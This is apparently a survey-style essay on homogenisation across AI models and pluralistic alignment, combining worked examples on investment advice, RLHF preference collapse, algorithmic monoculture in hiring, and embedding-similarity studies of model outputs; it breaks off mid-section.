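# Homogenisation across deployed AI models and the diversity of human preferences

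## What convergence between AI models means and whom it could fail

Homogenisation is a narrowing of the range of outputs or behaviour within one AI model, across several models, or across the people who use them. It has become a concern because a few AI systems now advise many people, who do not all want the same things.

Anna and Ben are two invented savers. Both are forty, and each has $50,000 that they won't need for ten years. Anna would accept seeing the sum fall by a third in a bad year for a chance of doubling it. Ben wants above all to know that the money will still be there. They ask different chatbots how to invest it, without thinking to mention any of this, and both chatbots recommend 60 per cent in shares and 40 per cent in bonds. This is competent general advice, but it is probably too cautious for Anna and too risky for Ben. If Ben then asks a third chatbot for a second opinion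 and gets the same answer, he may well take the agreement as confirmation.

### Language models and their defaults

A chatbot runs on a language model. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It then writes by making such predictions repeatedly, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A further stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant, often by using human ratings of its answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that the usual methods are based on the assumption that a model should fit the "average" human preference, which treats differences between people as noise.

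Anna and Ben each received a default response, which is what a model recommends when the user has stated no preference. Defaults have the most influence on people like them, who do not realise which of their wishes are relevant to the question.

### Three levels of homogenisation

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares AI and human legal judgments, distinguishes repetition within a single model's outputs from similarity across different models. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a third concern, that reliance on a few systems may narrow the range of work their users produce. Any of the three can occur without the others.

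Suppose a saver can reasonably choose either shares or a savings account, and savers left to themselves would split evenly. If model A always recommends shares and model B always recommends the account, each model repeats itself but the two give different answers. Savers who divide their questions equally between the models and follow the advice stay evenly split. If both models instead recommend each choice half the time, neither repeats itself, but they are interchangeable because a saver who moves from A to B meets the same mix of answers, even though any two particular answers match only half the time. Now suppose both models vary their answers, with A leaning towards shares and B towards the account. If someone posts one of A's answers online and thousands of savers copy it, the savers' choices converge even though the models have not.

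*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, argues that researchers often treat surface similarity as evidence that ideas have converged, although either can occur without the other. Two chatbots may explain investment risk in nearly the same sentences but recommend different portfolios, or recommend the same portfolio in quite different language.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a measured level of agreement between models is meaningful only against a baseline, the level expected without homogenisation. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of a set of true-or-false questions correctly will agree on 82 per cent of them even if their errors are unrelated, because both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If some questions are harder than others, the expected agreement is higher still,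 since both models will tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Answers to requests for advice cannot be scored this way, so researchers often use the spread of human answers as the baseline and must then decide which humans to count.

### How a preference can go unrepresented

Ben's wish for safety could fail to shape the advice he gets in several ways. In the mildest case, every chatbot's default advice is too risky for him, but he can fix this by stating his preference in one sentence, provided he knows that this matters and the model acts on it.

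He is worse off if no model adopts the preference when he states it. A chatbot might still treat him as a typical saver, or it might stereotype him. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a model given a description of a person's group can rely on stereotypes instead of what members of that group actually prefer.

The last possibility is harder to notice. The chatbot acknowledges that safety comes first for Ben and discusses his reasons with some care, but still recommends 60 per cent in shares. Steerability therefore means here how much a model's recommendation, and not only its wording, changes when a person states their preferences. Measuring this requires cases designed for the purpose. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, for example, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical cases,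 each with two reasonable but incompatible recommendations, so that they could record what a model chose separately from the values it mentioned.

An unchanged recommendation can still be right, however. If one option is better for Ben even by his own standards, a good adviser should keep recommending it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore test whether the output is faithful to the stated preference, not just whether it changes.

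Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether models resemble each other, whether their defaults cover the range of human preferences, and whether a given model adapts to the person using it. If all chatbots shared one default but followed Ben's instructions, he would only need to add a sentence saying what he wants. Chatbots could also have very different defaults that are all too bold for him.

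### Risk attitude and preference-sensitive decisions

Anna and Ben differ in risk attitude, which is how cautiously or boldly someone acts at a given level of perceived risk, meaning how large they think the danger is. Suppose both put the chance of a loss over ten years at one in ten, and Anna invests while Ben does not. A third saver might be as bold as Anna but stay out of the market because she puts the chance at one in two. Better information could change her mind, whereas Ben's choice doesn't come from misjudging the risk.

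Psychologists make the same distinction. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, a widely used questionnaire described in *Contextual modulation of preferred social distance during the Covid-19 pandemic*, can ask people both how risky an activity seems and how likely they are to engage in it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to AI models in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separating a model that misjudges a risk from one that prefers a certain attitude towards it. Human risk attitudes are not simple to measure, though. According to *Testing Risk-Taking Behavior in Chinese Undergraduate Students*, experiments using gambles and similar choices have given different results with different methods, and the same person has behaved inconsistently across situations.

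Preference heterogeneity means that people who face the same facts can want different things. It matters most in preference-sensitive decisions, where all the options are reasonable and the best one depends on what the person values. The term "preference-sensitive" comes from medicine. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's brief *Preference-sensitive care* applies it to treatments with significant trade-offs for the quality or length of a patient's life.

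Cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate is one of its examples, and a large British trial shows what the patient has to weigh. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,643 men to regular monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After a median of 15 years, 3.1 per cent of the monitoring group had died of the cancer, against 2.2 per cent of the surgery group and 2.9 per cent of the radiotherapy group, differences that chance could easily explain. But the cancer had spread in 9.4 per cent of the monitoring group and in about 5 per cent of each of the other groups. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments*, which grouped men by the treatment they actually received, found that 85 per cent of those who had surgery reported erectile dysfunction six years later, compared with 53 per cent of those who stayed on monitoring. These figures do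 not apply directly to patients today because, as *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* notes, monitoring in the trial relied mainly on a blood test and lacked modern imaging. Patients still have to weigh the risk of the cancer spreading against the side effects of treatment, and two men with identical scans can reasonably choose differently.

Investment offers a close parallel. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Asset Allocation, Diversification, and Rebalancing* (2019) calls the division of savings between shares, bonds and cash "a very personal" matter that depends largely on how long the investor can wait and on their ability and willingness to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. Anna and Ben can wait equally long but differ in their willingness to risk losses. Financial regulation requires advice to fit a client's goals,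 circumstances, and ability and willingness to take risk, a duty called suitability.

### When similarity is harmless

Agreement between models is not bad in itself. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types according to what kind of variation a user would find meaningful. A model should give the same answer every time it is asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country. If it is asked how many divisors 196 has, it may vary the method but not the result. Creative writing and requests for advice or opinions, such as what to buy for Mother's Day, are at the other end of the list. No one can verify a single correct answer to these requests, and different views are part of what the user wants.

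Sorensen and colleagues similarly distinguish correct answers, which someone can verify conclusively or which the overwhelming majority of people would accept, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or the agreement of a significant part of the population. Medical questions can have either kind of answer. The Dartmouth Atlas Project contrasts early breast cancer with hip fracture. Removing the breast and removing only the tumour lead to about the same survival in early breast cancer, but surgical repair is the universally accepted treatment for hip fracture, so uniform advice about it is good medicine.

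Many real requests mix the two. Every chatbot should give a prostate patient the same death rates, for example, but uniformity can do harm when chatbots go from those rates to a recommendation.

Variation among human advisers has not always helped the people they advise. The Dartmouth Atlas Project found that in 1992–93, 48 per cent of women on Medicare (the US public insurance scheme for older people) with early breast cancer had breast-sparing surgery in Elyria, Ohio, compared with 1 per cent in Rapid City, South Dakota. A reporter who visited Rapid City found that one surgeon performed nearly all the region's breast cancer operations, strongly favoured removing the breast, and did not offer the alternative. Practice varied widely among American surgeons, but it followed their own opinions rather than their patients' wishes, so the variation did little for a woman in Rapid City who wanted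 to keep her breast. Variety among chatbots could be just as useless to their users if it is unrelated to what those users want.

### Three senses of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism, each a way for a model to serve people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", political science's term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a particular value or perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

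Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three standards with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under the Overton standard, the answer should cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping the present rules. Under the steerable standard, a model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility should reason consistently from that priority. Under the distributional standard, if residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent across the three positions, the model should produce the positions in those shares.

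Each standard has weaknesses. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless choice creates false balance. Steering requires limits on which perspectives a model may adopt, and broad labels hide differences among the people they describe. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it is an odd goal for personal advice. Suppose 70 of every 100 savers want cautious advice and 30 want bold advice. A model that always recommends caution suits 70 of them. A model that matches the population by recommending caution to a random 70 per cent suits only 58 on average (49 cautious savers and 9 bold ones). The bold savers do better under the second model, but most of them still get advice that does not suit them. To suit all 100, a model has to find out what each saver wants and act on it.

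A model can also match a population overall while being wrong about the groups within it. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group prefer a certain option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reproduces the overall figure of 50 per cent, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about where personalisation (fitting a model to one individual) belongs in this scheme. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, arguing that accurately predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Ben's pressing question is whether the model fits him, but answering it would not be enough to tell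 a regulator whether cautious savers as a group get worse advice.

### Where the concern came from

The worry about too much agreement predates chatbots. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied employers and lenders who all screen applicants with the same algorithm. This resembles planting fields with a single crop, which one pathogen can destroy. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea of monoculture to systems built in similar ways, for instance with shared training data. They used the term "outcome homogenization" for the harm that concerned them, in which every decision-maker rejects the same person. In this broader sense, monoculture means that many decisions rely on the same model or on models that behave alike.

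Ben can tell a chatbot what to value, which a job applicant cannot do with a screening algorithm. Researchers who studied hiring therefore had little reason to ask whether a model adapts. Those who study chatbots have to ask, and their evidence comes from different kinds of study. Text comparisons mainly show whether models resemble each other. Surveys of preferences and experiments on risk compare model defaults with the range of human answers. Medical cases and audits of financial advice can test both the default and the response to a stated wish, and other experiments try to fit a model to one individual. Only data from real users can show how often people state their wishes.

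## Theory: why models may become alike and what that costs users

Chatbots could come to give the same default answers because companies build them from similar material, or because training on human ratings makes a model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. Much of the theory about how this harms users was developed for hiring, which differs from advice in ways that change the conclusions.

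### Shared material

Companies that build language models gather much of their training text from the same public sources and train their models in broadly the same way, first on text prediction and then with post-training. Some also train new models on the outputs of an existing model, called the teacher, and the new model learns to give each answer about as often as the teacher does. Models from two companies that use the same teacher can therefore inherit the same leaning towards cautious portfolios, even if the companies exchange nothing.

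Bommasani and colleagues call the idea that systems built from the same parts will tend to fail the same people the component-sharing hypothesis. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two lenders each wrongly turn down 20 per cent of applicants, unrelated errors would leave 4 per cent wrongly turned down by both. If the actual figure is 12 per cent, the ratio is 3.

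In one set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple prediction models on credit and census records. Models trained on the same people's records usually failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people from the same source, although the error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. When the task was to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, systems built on a shared pretrained model failed less uniformly than systems trained from scratch on those photographs. The researchers suspect that the pretrained model's much broader data kept the systems from picking up quirks of the smaller collection. Shared parts can make systems alike, but how developers adapt them also matters, and none of these systems was a chatbot.

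Measuring agreement between chatbots cannot settle the cause either. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and the more alike the models are, the harder it is to tell shared habits from hard questions. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard, so the excess agreement looked like noise. It emerged as they added other companies' models.

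### From a majority of raters to a default

Post-training can narrow a model's answers further. In a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

Suppose raters compare a cautious and a bold answer to a saver's question, and 60 per cent pick the cautious one. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is

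e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

This equals 60 per cent when the cautious answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 more than the bold one.

If the developer simply maximised the score, the chatbot would give the cautious answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this would happen even if raters split 51 to 49. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, and c is the share of cautious answers after training, the developer is maximising

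0.405c − β[c ln(c/0.5) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/0.5)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(c/(1 − c)) = 0.405/β, so the odds of a cautious answer are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With a weight of β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model is cautious 60 per cent of the time, as often as the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model is cautious 98 per cent of the time.

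The reference model's probabilities are rarely so even. In general, training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as tilting the original model by the reward. The table shows the results of training different reference models on the preferences of the same raters, 60 per cent of whom favour caution.

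| Cautious answers in the reference model | After training with a weight of 1 | After training with a weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

With a weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model was evenly split. Otherwise it keeps much of the reference model's leaning, whatever the raters think. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority view virtually disappears, "preference collapse". They sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model often gave one answer in the pair nearly all the probability. They suspect that differences in length explain some of this. The finding also concerns particular wordings, and a model can strongly favour one wording over another without strongly favouring caution over boldness.

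Theorists disagree about which part of the method to blame. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, because it passes on the reference model's bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of maximising the average score and treats the penalty as a brake that developers must tune carefully. The table is consistent with both views, because a heavy penalty preserves the reference model's bias while a light one exaggerates the majority's preference.

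The formula doesn't explain all repetition, because it implies that two answers with equal scores should keep the ratio they had in the reference model. A model that offered ten equally good portfolios before training would go on offering all ten. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can fail because a real model may be unable to reach the ideal mixture. Among the mixtures it can reach, those that earn the reward most reliably tend to concentrate on a few answers, and training moves towards them when the penalty is light. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

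### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model captures the raters' split perfectly, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which weakens the effect. The weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight. Raters can only choose among the answers they see, so if those answers are all alike, the ratings cannot show that raters would prefer something different.

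A more important assumption in the Bradley-Terry formula is that a 60–40 split means one answer is slightly better. The split could arise because every rater finds the cautious answer a little better but judges inconsistently, in which case a model that always gives that answer serves everyone. It could also arise because 60 per cent of raters are like Ben and 40 per cent are like Anna, each quite certain of what they want. The reward model receives the same data in both cases. Splits of this size are not unusual. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 per cent from two earlier projects with trained raters.

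In the calculation, a model trained on human ratings with a light penalty gives the majority's answer almost every time. This training does not "average" preferences, as people sometimes say, because an average of cautious and bold would be a moderate portfolio, or perhaps a 60–40 mixture of the two answers.

Pooled ratings also do not average preferences in the sense of adding up how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when ratings depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a rating but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent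 of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant gains 3.2 points per user on average, but the reward model scores it lower than leaving it out because four raters in five vote against it.

With more than two possible answers, the one most raters prefer may not come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited ratings of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 55 raters in 100 prefer a savings account to a mixed portfolio and the mixed portfolio to shares, while the other 45 prefer the mix to shares and shares to the account. The account beats each alternative 55 per cent of the time. The mix beats the account only 45 per cent of the time but always beats shares,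 so its average is 72.5 per cent and it comes first, although most raters wanted the account. This is one way a compromise such as 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds could become the standard advice. Raters can also gain by rating dishonestly, since the account would win if the 55 savers pretended to like the mix least.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. The Borda count does agree with average benefit in some cases, for instance when people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer. They propose that reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a set of ratings in which some raters had been instructed to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models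 detected the conflict without data on which instruction each rater had followed. Such a model could flag a question on which savers disagree, but it could not identify whether the user was Anna or Ben.

Xiao and colleagues instead change the training objective so that the chatbot gives each answer as often as the reward model implies. By their measure, this brought the two small models' answers 29 to 41 per cent closer to that target than the standard method did. Their first version made OPT-1.3B's text far less fluent, and they had to limit the correction to answers that were already fairly likely under the reference model. Even a perfect version would do little for individual savers, because matching the raters' shares does not reveal which saver wants which answer. Unsuitable advice would reach different savers instead of the same minority every time.

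### Whether this makes different models alike

Now suppose two companies train separate models, with a weight of 0.1 and even reference models, and each finds that 60 per cent of its raters favour caution. Models that copied the raters' split would give matching answers 52 per cent of the time, but the trained models match about 97 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the second company's raters favour boldness instead, the trained models match only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for models that copied the split.

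Training on ratings therefore magnifies the majority preference among each company's raters. It produces a monoculture only if the companies' raters lean the same way, which seems likely when the companies recruit similar people and give them similar instructions. Experiments are needed to test whether post-training shifts models' risk attitudes in a common direction.

### The hiring model

Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but neither can observe it. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but if both firms use it they get the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent errors. The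 firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

They proved that, however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, no matter what the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their evaluators. This happens because, when both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first hire, whereas an independent ranking would bring in new information.

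The proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its second candidate. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used the less accurate ranking.

For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair ranked in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a ranking by 0.5 for an evaluator and by 0.46 for the algorithm. An evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The two hires are worth 2.483 in total on average if both firms use evaluators, and 2.472 if both use the algorithm. Neither firm will switch back on its own, because the expected value of its hire would fall from 1.236 to 1.229. The loss in this example is under half a per cent.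 The theorem shows that a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off, but it does not show that the loss is large.

This loss in the quality of hires is separate from the outcome homogenisation that Bommasani and colleagues study. Employers could hire excellent people on average and still all reject the same applicant.

### When variety helps the person asking

In the hiring model, all firms want the same candidates. Savers want different portfolios, so variety among AI models has to help them in some other way.

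Suppose the percentage of their savings that people ideally want in shares follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of people want between 30 and 70. Let the loss from bad advice be the squared distance between the advice and the person's ideal, so being 20 points out is four times as bad as being 10 out. If every chatbot recommends 50, the average loss is 400, the square of the standard deviation.

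Now suppose there are three models, which recommend 30, 50 and 70. If everyone finds the model closest to their ideal, the average loss drops to about 84. If people end up with a model at random, it rises to about 667, well above the loss from a single default, because the models at 30 and 70 each suit one side of the population but are badly wrong for the other. If there is instead one model that starts at 50 and moves 80 per cent of the way towards each person's ideal, everyone is left with a fifth of their original distance from that ideal, and the average loss is 16.

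The choice of squared distance affects the numbers but not the order, as the last column shows.

| Arrangement | Average squared distance | Average distance in points |
|---|---|---|
| One default at 50 | 400 | 16.0 |
| Models at 30, 50 and 70, each person with the nearest | 84 | 6.8 |
| The same three models, assigned at random | 667 | 20.9 |
| One model that moves 80 per cent of the way | 16 | 3.2 |

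Variety between models therefore helps only people who can find their match. On the squared measure, three models do better than one default only if at least 46 per cent of savers find the nearest model, assuming the rest choose at random. Finding the nearest model is hard for someone like Ben, who did not think to mention his wish for safety and cannot know which chatbot leans towards it.

The adaptive model depends on learning what each person wants. If the errors in its estimates of people's ideals have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to the ideals themselves, the average loss rises from 16 to 80, about the same as with perfect matching among three models. At a standard deviation of 24.5 points, the average loss reaches 400, the same as giving everyone the default.

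Average losses also don't show which users lose most. If Anna's ideal is 90 per cent in shares, a default of 50 gives her a loss of 1,600, four times the average. Her loss is 400 with the nearest of the three models and 64 with the adaptive model.

Variety may also have a benefit that the calculation leaves out. A saver who asks three chatbots and gets 30, 50 and 70 learns that the answer depends on something and may start to ask what, whereas three identical answers would give no hint of this.

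### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan, who co-wrote the hiring model, has since argued that critics overstate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine several objections, mostly as they apply to hiring.

They find the objection about exclusion unconvincing. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though different algorithms may leave out different people. Under a single algorithm, a candidate misses out only by ranking in the bottom ten. Under 90 algorithms, a candidate can miss out even if none of them ranks the candidate that low. For example, someone whom all 90 rank second can still end up without a job if each firm's first choice is a different person.

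Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Many separate judgements, each with its own errors, can contain more information than one judgement. They reply that a single system can combine those judgements into an ensemble. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and compared a shared ranking with one source of error, separate rankings for each firm, and a shared ensemble ranking based on the average of the separate ones. Firms hired the best candidates with the ensemble, slightly weaker ones with separate rankings, and the weakest with the ordinary shared ranking. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building such an ensemble may be impractical, since someone would still have to produce all the separate judgements.

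The objection they consider perhaps the most compelling is that a monoculture explores too little. If everyone relies on the same record of what has worked, an option that does badly in its first few trials may never be tried again. They prove that, over a long enough period, a population with one shared record is more likely to misidentify the better of two options than one split into groups with separate records. They add that this matters less if people's preferences differ enough, because people with unusual tastes try things that others would not. They also suggest that a monoculture could recover some of the benefits of variety through randomisation or personalisation.

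A second reply puts a limit on the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the hiring model, which Jon Kleinberg co-wrote, to any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources of advice. It shows that the best possible total value of the people hired is never more than twice the total when every firm chooses its source selfishly and none can gain by switching.

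The argument divides the people hired under the best arrangement into those whom an earlier firm would already have taken under the selfish arrangement and those still available when their firm's turn comes. If the first group accounts for at least half the value, the selfish arrangement has secured that half. Otherwise, the second group accounts for at least half. Each firm could get at least the value of its own hires in that group by switching to the source it uses under the best arrangement. Since by assumption no firm gains from switching, the selfish arrangement must already be worth at least half the best.

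A guarantee of half is weak, though better than none, and it holds only under two conditions. All firms must value any given candidate equally, and each ranking must be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss can grow without limit if there is no limit on how far rankings can violate the second condition.

### From hiring to advice

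Many of these results depend on places being scarce. In the hiring model, welfare falls because a firm that hires a candidate takes that person away from its rivals, so the second firm has to go further down a shared list. But Anna can buy a mixed portfolio without preventing Ben from buying the same one, so the theorem does not by itself show that giving savers the same advice is harmful.

The best-known defence does not apply to advice either. It relies on a fixed number of jobs, which guarantees that the same number of people miss out. The number of people who receive unsuitable advice can vary. It could be zero if models adapted well, or very large if they shared a default that suited few people. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the number who miss out is not always fixed, using the example of film prizes. Every jury can give its award to the same actor, so juries that all use one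 ranking would leave more actors without a prize than juries that judge separately. They leave medicine to future work because its structure is different.

Bommasani and colleagues' measure is easier to transfer because it only requires a definition of failure for each person. A researcher could count the patients for whom every chatbot recommends a treatment that conflicts with their stated wishes, then compare that count with the one expected if the chatbots failed independently.

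The bound of 2 assumes that everyone agrees on what is valuable, so it does not apply when people's preferences differ. Kleinberg and colleagues cite older work on matching markets where participants value the options differently. In those markets, the comparable loss can grow with the square root of the number of participants.

The same distinction applies to ensembles. Averaging several models' estimates can cancel their errors when a question has a correct answer, such as the death rate after prostate surgery, but it removes useful differences when the answer depends on the person. The average of 30, 50 and 70 is 50, which is the single default again, with its loss of 400. Randomisation gives a chance of success to applicants who would otherwise fail everywhere, but for savers it amounts to random assignment, with a loss of 667. Of the three remedies, only personalisation addresses differences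 in what people want.

The argument about exploration applies to advice, so society has a reason to serve unusual preferences well. If chatbots steer every patient towards the established treatment, doctors learn little about the alternatives. Patients who get a less common treatment because they want it also produce evidence that can help other patients.

Some advice does concern scarce things, such as appointments with a particular surgeon. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated such a case with 50 AI agents that each had to choose among 20 haulage companies every day for a month. On the first day, the same company was the most common first choice among agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It attracted up to 76 per cent of requests and could not serve them all. Spreading the agents across the three developers had no clear effect.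 Showing how much capacity each company had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the benefit to the customers. The favourite may simply have been a good choice, since a fixed scoring rule with no language model also concentrated demand heavily. When good options are scarce, information about crowding may help more than a wider choice of models.

### Whether competition separates models

Companies that sell chatbots have a reason to stand out, and Hedden and Raghavan rely partly on such market forces to limit the harm. This would work only if models can differ when that is profitable, and if companies find it profitable to make them differ in ways that serve neglected users.

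Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested the first with 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. They answered 12 open questions by naming something, such as a city, a colour or a month. One group of people only had to give a valid answer, a second earned a bonus for matching an unseen partner, and a third earned a bonus for differing from one. The models received similar instructions, with a promised reward in place of money. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

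| Pairing | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

When the rules rewarded difference, two different models agreed about a quarter as often as they did with no incentive, but still more than twice as often as people did. The effect varied widely between models. Agreement between copies of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 65 per cent to 11 per cent, while agreement between copies of Gemma3-27B stayed above 90 per cent. Many models wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure, but then chose the same obscure answers as each other. Instructing a model to list many valid answers and choose one at random helped, as did raising the randomness of its output, but people still did better.

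The tested models date from November 2025 or earlier, and naming a city is very different from advising a saver. The experiment also tested whether a model can differ from another on request, whereas a company can train its model to behave differently. Ballestero and colleagues therefore show that variety will not reliably appear by itself when agents built on these models would benefit from it, but they do not show that companies cannot create it.

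It is less clear whether companies would want to. Suppose again that savers' ideals centre on 50, and that each saver picks the chatbot closest to their own ideal. Two companies that both recommend 50 split the market evenly. If one moves to 30 to serve cautious savers, it keeps only those whose ideal is below 40, or 31 per cent. With five companies at 50, each has 20 per cent, so the same move would increase a company's share. But moving only to 48 would increase it more, to 48 per cent, until the others responded. Competition for the most users can therefore reward a company for being slightly different while leaving Ben, at the cautious end, about as badly served as before. Even this reward depends on savers knowing which chatbot is closest to what they want.

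## Comparing the texts that different models write

The simplest way to find out whether chatbots resemble each other is to send them all the same request and compare their answers. This requires a way to measure similarity and a baseline to judge the result against. Studies of model-written text disagree about homogenisation largely because they make these two choices differently.

### How embedding similarity works

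Most of the studies use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it to give related texts similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The usual measure of likeness, cosine similarity, depends only on the angle between two arrows:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b).

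Suppose three answers had lists of only two numbers: (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). All three arrows have length 5. The pair (3, 4) and (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, because the arrows point almost the same way. The pair (3, 4) and (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0, because they are at right angles.

Researchers measure within-model repetition by collecting, say, 50 answers from one model and averaging the similarity of all 1,225 pairs. They measure between-model similarity by pairing every answer from one model with every answer from another.

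A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how the same embedding model scores other pairs of texts, because different embedding models can give the same pair different scores. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two answers share 80 per cent of their words or ideas.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied this method on a large scale. They extracted 26,070 open-ended requests, those with many reasonable answers, from logs of real conversations with GPT-4 models. About 58 per cent asked for creative content, such as a motto or a product description, so the study concerns writing more than personal advice. The researchers gave 100 of the requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

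The models repeated themselves even with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. In 79 per cent of combinations of model and request, the average similarity among a model's own answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 for most pairs of models. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

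In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

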